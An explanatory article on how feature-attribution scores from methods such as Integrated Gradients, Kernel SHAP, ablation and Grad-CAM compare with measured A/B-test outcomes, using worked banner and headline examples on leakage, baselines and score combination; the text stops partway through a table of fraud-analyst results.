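# Checking feature-attribution scores against measured changes in real-world outcomes

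## What does an attribution score say, and what can it be checked against?

Feature-attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a word in a text or a patch of a picture, contributed to it. Engineers use the scores to find out what a model relies on. Other people use them to decide what to change in the world, and an experiment can test whether those changes have the intended effect.

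Web shops routinely test changes by showing the old page to some visitors and the new page to others, then counting the clicks. In *Neural Insights for Digital Marketing Content Design*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on tens of thousands of pieces of Amazon marketing content to predict how often viewers would click, then used attribution methods to score the words. Phrases such as "free trial" and "free game" had high average scores, while "credit card" and "applicable taxes" had low ones. A marketer who reads those scores might replace the line about taxes with an offer of a free trial. When the shop tests the new page against the old one, the question is whether the marketer could have predicted the difference in clicks from the scores.

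### Scores, baselines and additivity

A model here is a function, fitted to past examples, that takes an input and returns a number, the prediction. For Kong and colleagues, the input is a piece of content (its image, its text, its place on the site and some hand-made categories) and the prediction is a click rate. A feature is any part of the input that gets its own score, such as a word, an image patch, an atom in a molecule or a letter of DNA. Scores can be positive or negative, and a phrase that lowers the prediction has a negative score.

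"Down" needs a point of comparison. That is the baseline, a reference input against which the method counts each contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, list the usual choices: all zeros, the average of the data, an example drawn from the data, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of a picture. Most of the methods they cover aim at additivity (their own terms are completeness and local accuracy). With $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $x'$ for the baseline and $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$, additivity means

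$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d = f(x) - f(x').$$

In some versions the scores sum to the prediction itself. Kong and colleagues rescale their scores to make this hold.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many sets of scores satisfy additivity, because it is one equation with $d$ unknown scores. The scores also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), which can be read as a model that predicts an extra click only when the words "free" and "trial" both appear. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature on the way from baseline to input, gives each word one half against a blank baseline. Against a baseline that already contains "free", it gives "trial" all the credit and "free" none. Neither result is a mistake,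 because they compare the same model's prediction with different baselines.

An editor makes yet another comparison, between the current wording and a new one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for methods that satisfy additivity and linearity (if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs), a positive score does not in general mean that increasing the feature raises the model's output. So it is an open question how well a given method's scores predict an edit's effect on the model's output, let alone on real visitors.

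### Measuring the outcome

The standard way to measure how a change affects visitors is a randomised A/B test. The website assigns each visitor at random to the control (usually the existing page) or the treatment (the changed page) and logs what they do. Because assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average, so a difference in behaviour too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the change.

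*Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), shows how a comparison without randomisation can mislead. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes cancel their subscriptions less often, because heavy users see more of both and also stay longer. The chapter also describes a small edit that had a large effect. In 2012 an employee at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, proposed lengthening the titles of adverts with the first line of the text below. The idea stayed in a backlog for more than six months, and when a developer tested it, revenue rose by 12%.

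For clicks, the measured outcome is a success rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the site showed the version. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports a test in which the US publisher Upworthy compared two headlines for one article. The first headline got 120 clicks from 4,155 showings (2.89%), and the second got 41 from 4,080 (1.00%). The gap of about 1.9 percentage points is large for this site, where the average rate across all tests was 1.52%. In another test in the same table, the two headlines got 15 clicks from 2,675 showings (0.56%) and 19 from 2,639 (0.72%), a gap that chance could easily explain.

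Upworthy's tests are unusually useful because they are public. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the record of 32,487 tests run between January 2013 and April 2015. They also found that from late June 2013 to early January 2014, the cache the site used to handle heavy traffic apparently served only one version at a time, so tests from those months do not count as fully randomised.

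### Edit pairs and three kinds of change

An edit pair is two versions of one item that differ in known parts, each with a measured outcome. Headline tests provide many such pairs. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) compares Upworthy headlines for the same article with the same image, so that only the wording differs. In one pair, the click rates are 12.3% and 5.5%. Molecules that differ by a few atoms and stretches of DNA that differ by a letter can also form edit pairs, with a laboratory measurement as the outcome.

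Each edit pair yields three numbers. The outcome change is the measured outcome of the edited version minus that of the original. The predicted change is the model's prediction for the edited version minus its prediction for the original. The score change is the sum of the edited parts' attribution scores in the edited version minus the same sum in the original.

An invented example shows how the three can differ. A banner reads "Unlimited songs. Credit card required." and the shop changes the second phrase to "Free trial." The baseline is a blank banner, for which the model predicts a click rate of 1.0%. All scores and changes are in percentage points.

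| | Old banner | New banner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "Unlimited songs" | +0.7 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Score of the edited phrase | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 (score change) |
| Prediction | 1.4% | 2.1% | +0.7 (predicted change) |
| Measured click rate | 1.5% | 1.9% | +0.4 (outcome change) |

Additivity holds in both columns: 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.4 − 1.0, and 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.1 − 1.0. But the edited phrase's score changed by 0.1 less than the prediction did, because the score of "Unlimited songs" also changed, although nobody edited that phrase. This is leakage, the part of a predicted change that appears in the scores of unedited features. Perhaps the model has learned that songs appeal more when they come with a free trial. Leakage doesn't explain the gap between the predicted change of +0.7 and the measured change of +0.4. Either the model overestimated the edit's effect on visitors, or chance affected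 the measured rates.

One edit pair proves little, so the test needs many pairs and a measure of how closely the two lists of changes move together. Kong and colleagues use the usual measure, the Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 to +1. If the two lists are plotted against each other, +1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

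For example, four edit pairs might have score changes of 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 and outcome changes of 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Both lists average 0.1. Subtracting that average from every entry, multiplying the results pair by pair and adding the products gives 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.31. The squared deviations sum to 0.46 for the score changes and 0.26 for the outcome changes. The correlation is 0.31 divided by the square root of 0.46 × 0.26, or about 0.90.

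The correlation of 0.90 is high, even though the last two pairs are in the wrong order. It would still be 0.90 if every score were ten times larger, so a high correlation does not mean that the scores are the right size. Outcome agreement is how closely score changes track outcome changes over many edit pairs. Most authors report it as a correlation like this one.

### Four yardsticks

Measured outcomes are the least common of the four things against which researchers have checked attribution scores.

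The oldest way to check attribution scores is to ask people to rate the highlighted words or pixels. Their ratings measure plausibility, meaning how convincing the scores look to people. A more demanding test has people use the scores. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 participants predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted stretches of a curve. This test shows whether an explanation helps someone anticipate the model.

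Other tests compare the scores with a region or feature that the experimenter knows about in advance. The region may be a box that an annotator has drawn around a dog in a photograph. Experimenters can also plant the feature themselves. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects into pictures of scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, so the object had to matter more to the first network. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) also modify a dataset to create a known answer. Such tests can show whether a method finds a feature that ought to matter, provided that the model uses it. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that a model can be right on every example without having learned the intended feature.

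The third yardstick is how far the model's prediction moves when the experimenter removes or alters part of the input. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the true importance of a part as the prediction with it minus the prediction without it. This test can show faithfulness, which is how well the scores describe what the model does, whether or not the model is right about the world.

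Finally, scores can be checked against the measured outcome. Agreement with the outcome can show whether the scores, together with the model behind them, are a usable guide to what happens when somebody makes the edit. Kong and colleagues used this check because their marketers wanted to know how a change would affect clicks, which they could not learn from the existing measures of faithfulness and stability.

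### Between the model and the world

Attribution scores are hard to check against measured outcomes, mainly because no one can observe the true contribution of a single feature. An experiment gives only one click rate for a whole page, and that rate depends on the visitors rather than on the model the scores describe.

Kong and colleagues assume that every feature contributes to the real success rate, that these contributions add up to it, and that the individual contributions are unknown. An edit pair only partly solves this problem, because it shows the combined effect of everything that changed, given the features that stayed the same.

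Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two notions of ground truth: the features responsible for the outcome in the process that generates the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. They use the second, as most evaluation work does. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) had already argued that attribution methods face the same choice and that the right answer depends on the application, with credit risk and biological discovery as their two examples. Checking scores against outcomes means comparing numbers that describe the model with a quantity that describes the data-generating process.

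How closely a model's choices match readers' actual clicks depends a lot on the model. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested language models on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click rates. When asked which headline it would click, an 8-billion-parameter model picked the one with the higher click rate in 53.7% of pairs, barely better than chance. After training on click records, the same model reached 86.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, got 72.1% when asked.

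When prompted, the small model also favoured headlines phrased as questions, which lower clicks. A faithful attribution method applied to that model should presumably give the question mark a positive score. An editor who took the score as advice would add question marks and lose readers, even though the score described the model correctly.

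## How do the four methods compute their scores, and what does each imply about an edit?

That question mark's score depends on the attribution method. Feature ablation, Integrated Gradients, Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM calculate different quantities, so they can give the same word in the same headline four different scores even when each is computed correctly. Some of those quantities don't predict how an edit will change the model's output, let alone real-world outcomes.

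A model small enough to work through by hand makes the differences visible. Suppose a banner can carry two phrases, "Free trial" ($a$) and "Unlimited songs" ($b$), where each letter is 1 if the phrase is there and 0 if it isn't. The model predicts clicks per thousand showings, over and above those of a blank banner:

$$f(a,b) = 2a + b + 3ab.$$

"Free trial" alone brings 2 clicks and "Unlimited songs" alone brings 1, but together they bring 6. The extra 3 clicks come from an interaction, an effect that needs both phrases. The baseline is the blank banner (0, 0), where the prediction is 0, and the input is the full banner (1, 1). Most of what follows depends on how a method credits those 3 extra clicks.

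### Feature ablation

Feature ablation replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the difference:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i).$$

Kong and colleagues use a vector of zeros as the replacement. On the full banner, taking out "Free trial" lowers the prediction from 6 to 1, so its score is 5. Taking out "Unlimited songs" lowers it from 6 to 2, for a score of 4.

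If an edit removes one phrase and changes nothing else, the model's prediction falls by exactly that phrase's ablation score. Adding the scores can give the wrong total when an edit changes several features. Here the scores 5 and 4 sum to 9, but removing the whole banner lowers the prediction by only 6, because each score includes all 3 joint clicks.

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) describes this as a common pitfall of ablation, which gives features too much credit when they need each other and too little when either would be enough. Suppose a different model predicts 6 clicks whenever the banner contains at least one of the two phrases. Removing either phrase alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. An editor who deletes both as useless loses all 6 clicks. Ablating the two phrases together would have revealed this, but every combination that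 somebody might edit needs a separate model run.

Kong and colleagues rescale the scores to restore additivity. If they multiply all the scores of one input by the same number, the ablation scores of 5 and 4 become 3.33 and 2.67. These add up to the required total of 6, but neither score still equals the effect of removing its feature.

### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of a prediction with respect to a feature is the rate at which the prediction changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a constant and adds the results, the gradient is that constant and fully describes the feature's effect. In a neural network, the gradient varies with the input, and its value at a given input can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that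 rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ alone produced the whole prediction.

Flat stretches like this are common in practice. In a 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues dimmed thirty random photographs to black and brightened them again while tracking the output of a large image classifier. For most photographs, the output had levelled off by a fifth of full brightness. In a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera", the pixels with the highest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas slightly raised the network's confidence in the label, from 0.994 to 0.997.

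Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

*Robust Explainability*, a tutorial by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), describes the integral as the average gradient along a straight line. A feature's score is that average times the change in the feature. On the line from the blank banner to the full one, both phrases are present to the same degree $\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 1. The gradient for $a$ is $2 + 3b$, which is $2 + 3\alpha$ on the line and averages 3.5. The gradient for $b$ is $1 + 3\alpha$ and averages 2.5. Each phrase's score is therefore the clicks it adds alone plus half of the joint clicks.

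At every small step along the line, the prediction changes by the sum of each feature's gradient times that feature's step. Over all the steps, these changes add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The method is additive because each score is the sum of one feature's terms, so the scores have the same total.

Software replaces the integral with a finite number of steps. With 10 steps, evaluating the gradient at the end of each, the banner scores are 3.65 and 2.65, and their sum of 6.3 is 5% too high. With 100 steps, the error is 0.5%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if it's off. When comparing an edit pair, a 5% error can hide a 2% change in the prediction.

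The scores also depend on the choice of a straight line as the path from the blank banner to the full one. If the path adds "Free trial" first and then "Unlimited songs", "Free trial" gets 2 clicks and "Unlimited songs" gets 4. In the reverse order, "Free trial" gets 5 and "Unlimited songs" gets 1. The scores sum to 6 on any path. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play identical roles and have identical values.

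*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that additivity gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 3.5 means 3.5 of the 6 predicted clicks. For one molecule in a chemistry model, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%. But a share of a total need not be the effect of an edit. Adding "Free trial" to the blank banner raises the prediction by 2, and removing it from the full banner lowers the prediction by 5. No edit that adds or removes the phrase changes the prediction by 3.5. The line between the two banners also passes through banners that don't exist, such as the halfway one, on which each phrase is 50% present.

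### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, the rule adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much the prediction rises when each one arrives. A feature's score is its average rise over all the orders. If $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and there are $d$ features in all, that average is

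$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Two phrases can be added in only two orders, and the Shapley value averages over them. "Free trial" adds 2 clicks if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its score is 3.5. "Unlimited songs" adds 1 or 4, so its score is 2.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores, but the match is due to this simple model. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods give different scores for $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". For an editor, though, the Integrated Gradients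 score of zero for $x_2$ is a poor guide, because setting $x_2$ to zero reduces the prediction from 1 to 0.

The exact formula needs a prediction for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP is a shortcut. It draws a sample of subsets, builds an input for each one with the other features absent, and runs the model on it. Then it fits a linear formula to those predictions,

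$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The fitted coefficients are the scores. Lundberg and Lee prove that they equal the Shapley values if the regression uses all the subsets and weights each by

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features present. With 15 features, a subset containing one feature weighs about 1,700 times as much as a subset containing seven. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input. That is how the method secures additivity.

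On the banner, the two scores must therefore sum to 6. The two remaining subsets contain one phrase each, and scores of 2 and 1 would fit them exactly. Those scores sum to 3 less than required, so least squares adds 1.5 to each, which again gives 3.5 and 2.5. On larger inputs, the method samples subsets at random, so two runs on the same banner can give different scores. The change in a score after an edit then includes sampling error from both versions.

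The method still has to replace absent features with something. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected prediction given the features that are present. Because this expectation is hard to estimate properly, they suggest assuming the features are independent and drawing values for the absent ones from the data. If the model is also assumed to be linear, the absent values can be replaced with averages.

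The values that replace a removed feature can determine whether a feature gets any score at all. For example, suppose a model uses only "Free trial", $f = 6a$, and half the banners in past data carried both phrases while half carried neither. For a banner with both phrases, the model predicts 6 clicks, which is 3 above the average, and the scores divide those 3 clicks between the phrases. If the calculation accounts for the correlation between the phrases, the presence of "Unlimited songs" implies that "Free trial" is present too, and each phrase gets 1.5. If it treats the phrases as independent, "Free trial" gets 3 and "Unlimited songs" gets 0. Deleting "Unlimited songs" doesn't change this model's prediction, so an editor needs the scores that assume independence. Sarpong and Commey note that Kernel SHAP assumes independence by default.

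Sarpong and Commey also report that researchers in risk management object to filling gaps independently, because it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, where its predictions may be worthless. I expect this objection to matter less than usual for edits, since an editor who separates two phrases that always appeared together also creates a combination that never occurs in the data. The model has to make a prediction for that new combination whatever the attribution method does, so a bad prediction there is an error in the model, not in the method.

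### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which process a picture through layers of activation maps. Each map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned pattern, perhaps an ear or a wheel, appears at each position. The method has five steps:

1. Run the picture through the network and keep the activation maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
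2. Compute the gradient of the prediction $y$ with respect to every cell of every map, and average it over the $Z$ cells of each map. This gives the map a weight, $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial y / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
3. At each position, add up the maps multiplied by their weights, $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$.
4. Optionally, set every negative result to zero.
5. Stretch the grid to the size of the picture.

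In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is 14 by 14, so on a picture 224 pixels wide, one cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. A cell that contains a small icon also covers some of the icon's surroundings, and stretching the grid smooths each value into the neighbouring cells. If a designer changes the icon, summing the scores over exactly the edited pixels therefore includes some of the score due to unedited pixels and misses some of the score due to the icon.

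Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want to show where the network finds evidence for a class, such as "dog". They argue that negative regions probably belong to other classes, and they found that keeping them made the method worse at locating objects. A model that predicts a click rate has no other classes. Its negative regions lower the predicted click rate, so a marketer would want to know about them.

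Suppose a banner cell containing a payment icon has a value of −0.8, and the shop deletes the icon, which brings the cell to 0. The score change is +0.8 if the method keeps negative values, but 0 if it discards them, because the cell then counts as 0 both before and after the edit. Replacing the icon with an element that has a value of +0.3 would change the score by +1.1 if negative values are kept and by +0.3 if they are discarded. Discarding negative values therefore hides harmful parts of the banner and understates the benefit of replacing them.

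Some versions keep the sign. *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks* (2019), whose networks predict a number, uses the weighted sum without step 4. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) produces two heat maps, one for positive effects and one for negative. Kong and colleagues also show marketers a positive and a negative map, but they don't say whether their Grad-CAM scores kept the negative values.

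Grad-CAM is not additive in general, even with the sign kept. Selvaraju and colleagues show that the values in the grid (before step 4) do sum to the output in networks whose output is a weighted sum of the averages of the maps. In other networks, the weights are gradients at the current input, so they have the same weakness as any other gradient where the prediction has gone flat.

### Leakage

Now remove "Free trial" from the full banner and score both versions with Integrated Gradients or exact Shapley values, against the same blank baseline.

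| | Full banner | "Free trial" removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "Free trial" | 3.5 | 0 | −3.5 (score change) |
| Score of "Unlimited songs" | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 (leakage) |
| Prediction | 6 | 1 | −5 (predicted change) |

Deleting the phrase lowers the model's prediction by 5 clicks, but the phrase's score accounts for only 3.5 of them. The other 1.5 come from the score of "Unlimited songs", which nobody edited. That score included half of the joint clicks, which occur only when both phrases are present.

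For any additive method with a fixed baseline, subtracting the old version's scores from the new version's gives

$$\text{predicted change} = \text{score change} + \text{leakage},$$

where leakage is the total change in the scores of the unedited features. The test that Kong and colleagues use adds up the scores of the edited parts only, so it leaves the leakage out. Their theoretical argument for the test shows why this can look harmless. It replaces one feature of a page with a higher-scoring one and concludes that the prediction must rise, because the scores of all the other features stay as they were. That holds only when there is no leakage.

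Leakage is zero if the edited and unedited features don't interact in the model. The prediction is then the sum of two terms, one for each group, and the scores of the unedited features depend only on their own term, which the edit doesn't change. In a linear model no features interact, so Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and ablation give identical scores if they share a baseline and fill in absent features from it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses a linear model in this way as a sanity check on SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It then tests the methods separately by switching features off inside a language model, on the ground that the scores themselves involve no intervention.

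Leakage grows with the number of words that interact. If an effect needs $k$ words together, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each word $1/k$ of it. Deleting one word removes the whole effect, but that word's score accounts for only $1/k$ of the loss. If a slogan works only when all four of its words are present, three quarters of the loss leaks when an edit deletes one word, and none leaks when it deletes all four. Leakage therefore depends on which words the edit deletes as well as on the model.

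Leakage can also give the predicted change the opposite sign from the score change. Let the model be $f = 3a + 5b - 4ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are two special offers that compete for attention. With both present, the model predicts 4 clicks, and both methods give $a$ a score of +1 and $b$ a score of +3. But removing $a$ raises the prediction from 4 to 5. The score change is −1, the leakage is +2, and the predicted change is +1. An editor who kept $a$ because of its positive score would be keeping an offer that lowers the predicted number of clicks.

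Ablation correctly gives $a$ a score of −1. In the original example, too, the score of the deleted phrase falls by 5, as much as the prediction does. The score of "Unlimited songs" also falls, from 4 to 1, but ablation scores don't sum to the prediction, so this fall is not a missing part of the predicted change. For single removals, ablation without rescaling is the better guide to the model. With rescaling, the score of the deleted phrase falls by only 3.33, and the rest of the predicted change appears in the scores of other phrases, as it does with the other methods.

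### How the baseline alters the scores

Integrated Gradients scores for the same removal look different against different baselines.

| Baseline $(a', b')$ | Scores on the full banner | Score change | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank banner (0, 0) | 3.5 and 2.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| Average banner (0.5, 0.5) | 2.125 and 1.625 | −4.25 | −0.75 |
| "Unlimited songs" only (0, 1) | 5 and 0 | −5 | 0 |
| The full banner itself (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | −5 | 0 |

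The predicted change is −5 in every row, and the baseline affects only how much of it leaks. For an interaction term $c\,ab$, when an edit changes $a$ and leaves $b$ alone, the leakage is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,(b - b')\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}).$$

Leakage grows with the strength of the interaction, the size of the edit, and the distance between the unedited feature and its baseline. A blank baseline tends to produce a lot of leakage because it is far from everything on the page, while an average banner is closer.

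Using the old version as the baseline removes leakage, because every unedited feature is then at its baseline value and scores zero. The edited features' scores add up to exactly the predicted change, whichever additive method is used. Comparing that sum with measured outcomes therefore tests the model's prediction rather than the attribution method. This baseline also requires the new version to exist, and a marketer deciding what to change has only the current page. Scores against a blank or average baseline are available at that point, so people use those as advice.

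Choosing a blank is also tricky. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that carries no signal and for which the model predicts about zero. They use a black image for pictures, and for text they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the network, with zeros. No real word has that embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words numbers close to zero.

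Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, lists other baselines, including all-white images, random noise and an image in which every pixel has the colour farthest from the original. Tan objects that most baselines in use look neutral to people but may not be neutral to the model. For example, a black image isn't neutral to a classifier that separates black images from white ones. Tan proposes searching for the input for which a classifier's predicted probabilities are spread most evenly across its classes. This method doesn't apply directly to a model that predicts click rates, because such a model has no classes.

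Integrated Gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so a black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero. A price printed in black gets no score, even if it strongly lowers the model's output. The choice of baseline can have a large effect on results for photographs. *IG2* (2024) reports a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in which Integrated Gradients scored 0.536 with a black baseline and 0.666 with baselines sampled from other images.

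Edit pairs add two requirements. First, both versions need the same baseline. If each page's baseline is a blurred copy of that page, the two sets of scores start from different predictions, and that difference drops out of the sum unnoticed. Second, the prediction at the baseline should be close to zero if the scores will be rescaled to sum to the full prediction.

The songs banner from the earlier example shows what happens otherwise. Its blank baseline had a predicted click rate of 1.0%, and the old version's scores summed to 0.4 percentage points while its prediction was 1.4%. Multiplying the scores so that they sum to the full prediction inflates them by a factor of 3.5. For the new version, where the scores summed to 1.1 and the prediction was 2.1%, the factor is only 1.9. This rescaling moves the edited phrase's score change from +0.6 to about +1.6 and the leakage from +0.1 to about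 −0.9, even though the model, the edit and the predicted change of +0.7 are the same as before.

### Combining the methods

Kong and colleagues also merge their four methods into one set of scores with principal component analysis (PCA), and this combination agreed best with their measured clicks. PCA is a general technique for summarising several columns of numbers in one. Here the table has a row for each part of the input and a column for each method. The analysis subtracts each column's average and often divides by its spread, so that a method with larger numbers doesn't dominate. With $M$ for the resulting table, it then looks for the weights $w$, one per method, that make the weighted sum of the columns vary as much as possible from row to row:

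$$w = \arg\max_{\|w\| = 1} \operatorname{Var}(Mw).$$

The combined scores are $Mw$, the first principal component. If the methods broadly agree, these scores resemble the average across methods, and a method that disagrees with the others gets little weight. Kong and colleagues, who take the idea from earlier work on attention maps, say the component captures the variance that the methods share. Combining the scores may well cancel out the quirks of a single method, but it does not remove errors that the methods share, such as those caused by using the same unsuitable baseline.

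The component's sign is arbitrary because if the weights $w$ give the largest variance, so do the weights $-w$. Which one the software returns depends on details of the algorithm. For example, the banner's Integrated Gradients scores (3.5 and 2.5) and ablation scores (5 and 4) both become +0.5 and −0.5 after subtracting their averages. The combined scores are then either +0.71 for "Free trial" and −0.71 for "Unlimited songs", or the other way round.

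The sign of a score hardly matters in a heat map that only shows where the scores are large, but it determines whether an edit should keep the phrase. If the software runs PCA separately on the old and new versions, the sign may flip in only one of them, which makes the score change meaningless. If it runs PCA once on all the data, a flip turns a correlation of +0.4 with the outcome changes into −0.4. The remedy is to set the sign by a rule that ignores the outcomes, such as requiring the component to correlate positively with the average of the methods. Choosing the sign that agrees better with the measured clicks would produce a positive correlation even from random scores. Kong and colleagues don't describe how they set the sign, or whether they ran the analysis per item or on all items at once.

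Subtracting averages can also turn positive scores into negative ones. In the banner example, both methods gave both phrases positive scores, but "Unlimited songs" has a combined score of −0.71 (or "Free trial" does, if the sign flips). The combined scores of a single item also now sum to zero, so multiplying them by a constant can't make them sum to the item's prediction. Fitting the weights on many items and then applying them to the original scores, without subtracting anything, avoids this. The kind of vote that Tan uses to pool several methods is simpler still and has no arbitrary sign to fix, because scores with the same sign reinforce each other and scores with opposite signs cancel.

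## Why not rely on human judgement or on the model's own response?

The methods can score the same banner differently, so a marketer has to decide which scores to trust. Testing every suggested edit on real visitors is slow. Two faster checks need no visitors. A marketer can ask people whether the scores make sense, or change the input and see how the model's prediction changes.

### Convincing maps can be wrong

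In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse plausibility (whether people find an explanation convincing) with faithfulness (whether it describes the model accurately). Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may rely on an untrustworthy prediction.

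People can't check faithfulness by looking at a map. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Subject expertise doesn't solve this. Zhou, Booth and colleagues imagine a network trained to detect cancer from X-rays, some of which come from a cancer centre that stamps a small watermark in the corner. The network may learn to detect the watermark instead. A map that highlights the tumour would look right to a radiologist but misrepresent how the model works. A correct map would highlight an empty-looking corner.

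Tidiness isn't a reliable guide either. Zhou, Booth and colleagues note that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, became popular for its cleaner maps, although it isn't clear that a correct map should be smooth. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as something the explainer wants rather than a property of the explanation, and calls pursuing it an ethical issue.

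Some attribution maps look sensible even though they don't depend on what the model has learned. To find them, researchers replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and recompute the scores. If the scores stay the same, the method explains nothing about the model (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026, citing work from 2018).

### Do explanations help people decide?

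It's reasonable to measure whether explanations improve people's decisions, since people use them, but even a clear improvement wouldn't establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, so their decisions would improve even though every highlight is random.

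In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues measured the usefulness of explanations under realistic conditions. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real purchases from a large online merchant. The merchant's model scores each purchase from 0 to 1000 for risk. The system approves most purchases below 500 and declines most above 617. Analysts handle those in between, which they can approve, decline or escalate to a senior colleague.

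The experiment had seven conditions with 500 purchases each. Analysts saw the purchase data alone, the data with the model's risk score, or the data, the score and an explanation of the score. Three conditions used real attribution methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME) and showed the six features with the largest attribution scores, in red if they pointed to fraud and green if they didn't. Of the two control conditions, one showed randomly chosen features and the other showed plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp.

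The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. Approving a fraudulent purchase cost three times its value, and blocking a legitimate one cost 0.8 times its value. Each escalation added ten minutes to the decision time.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Mean decision time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% |
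| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% |
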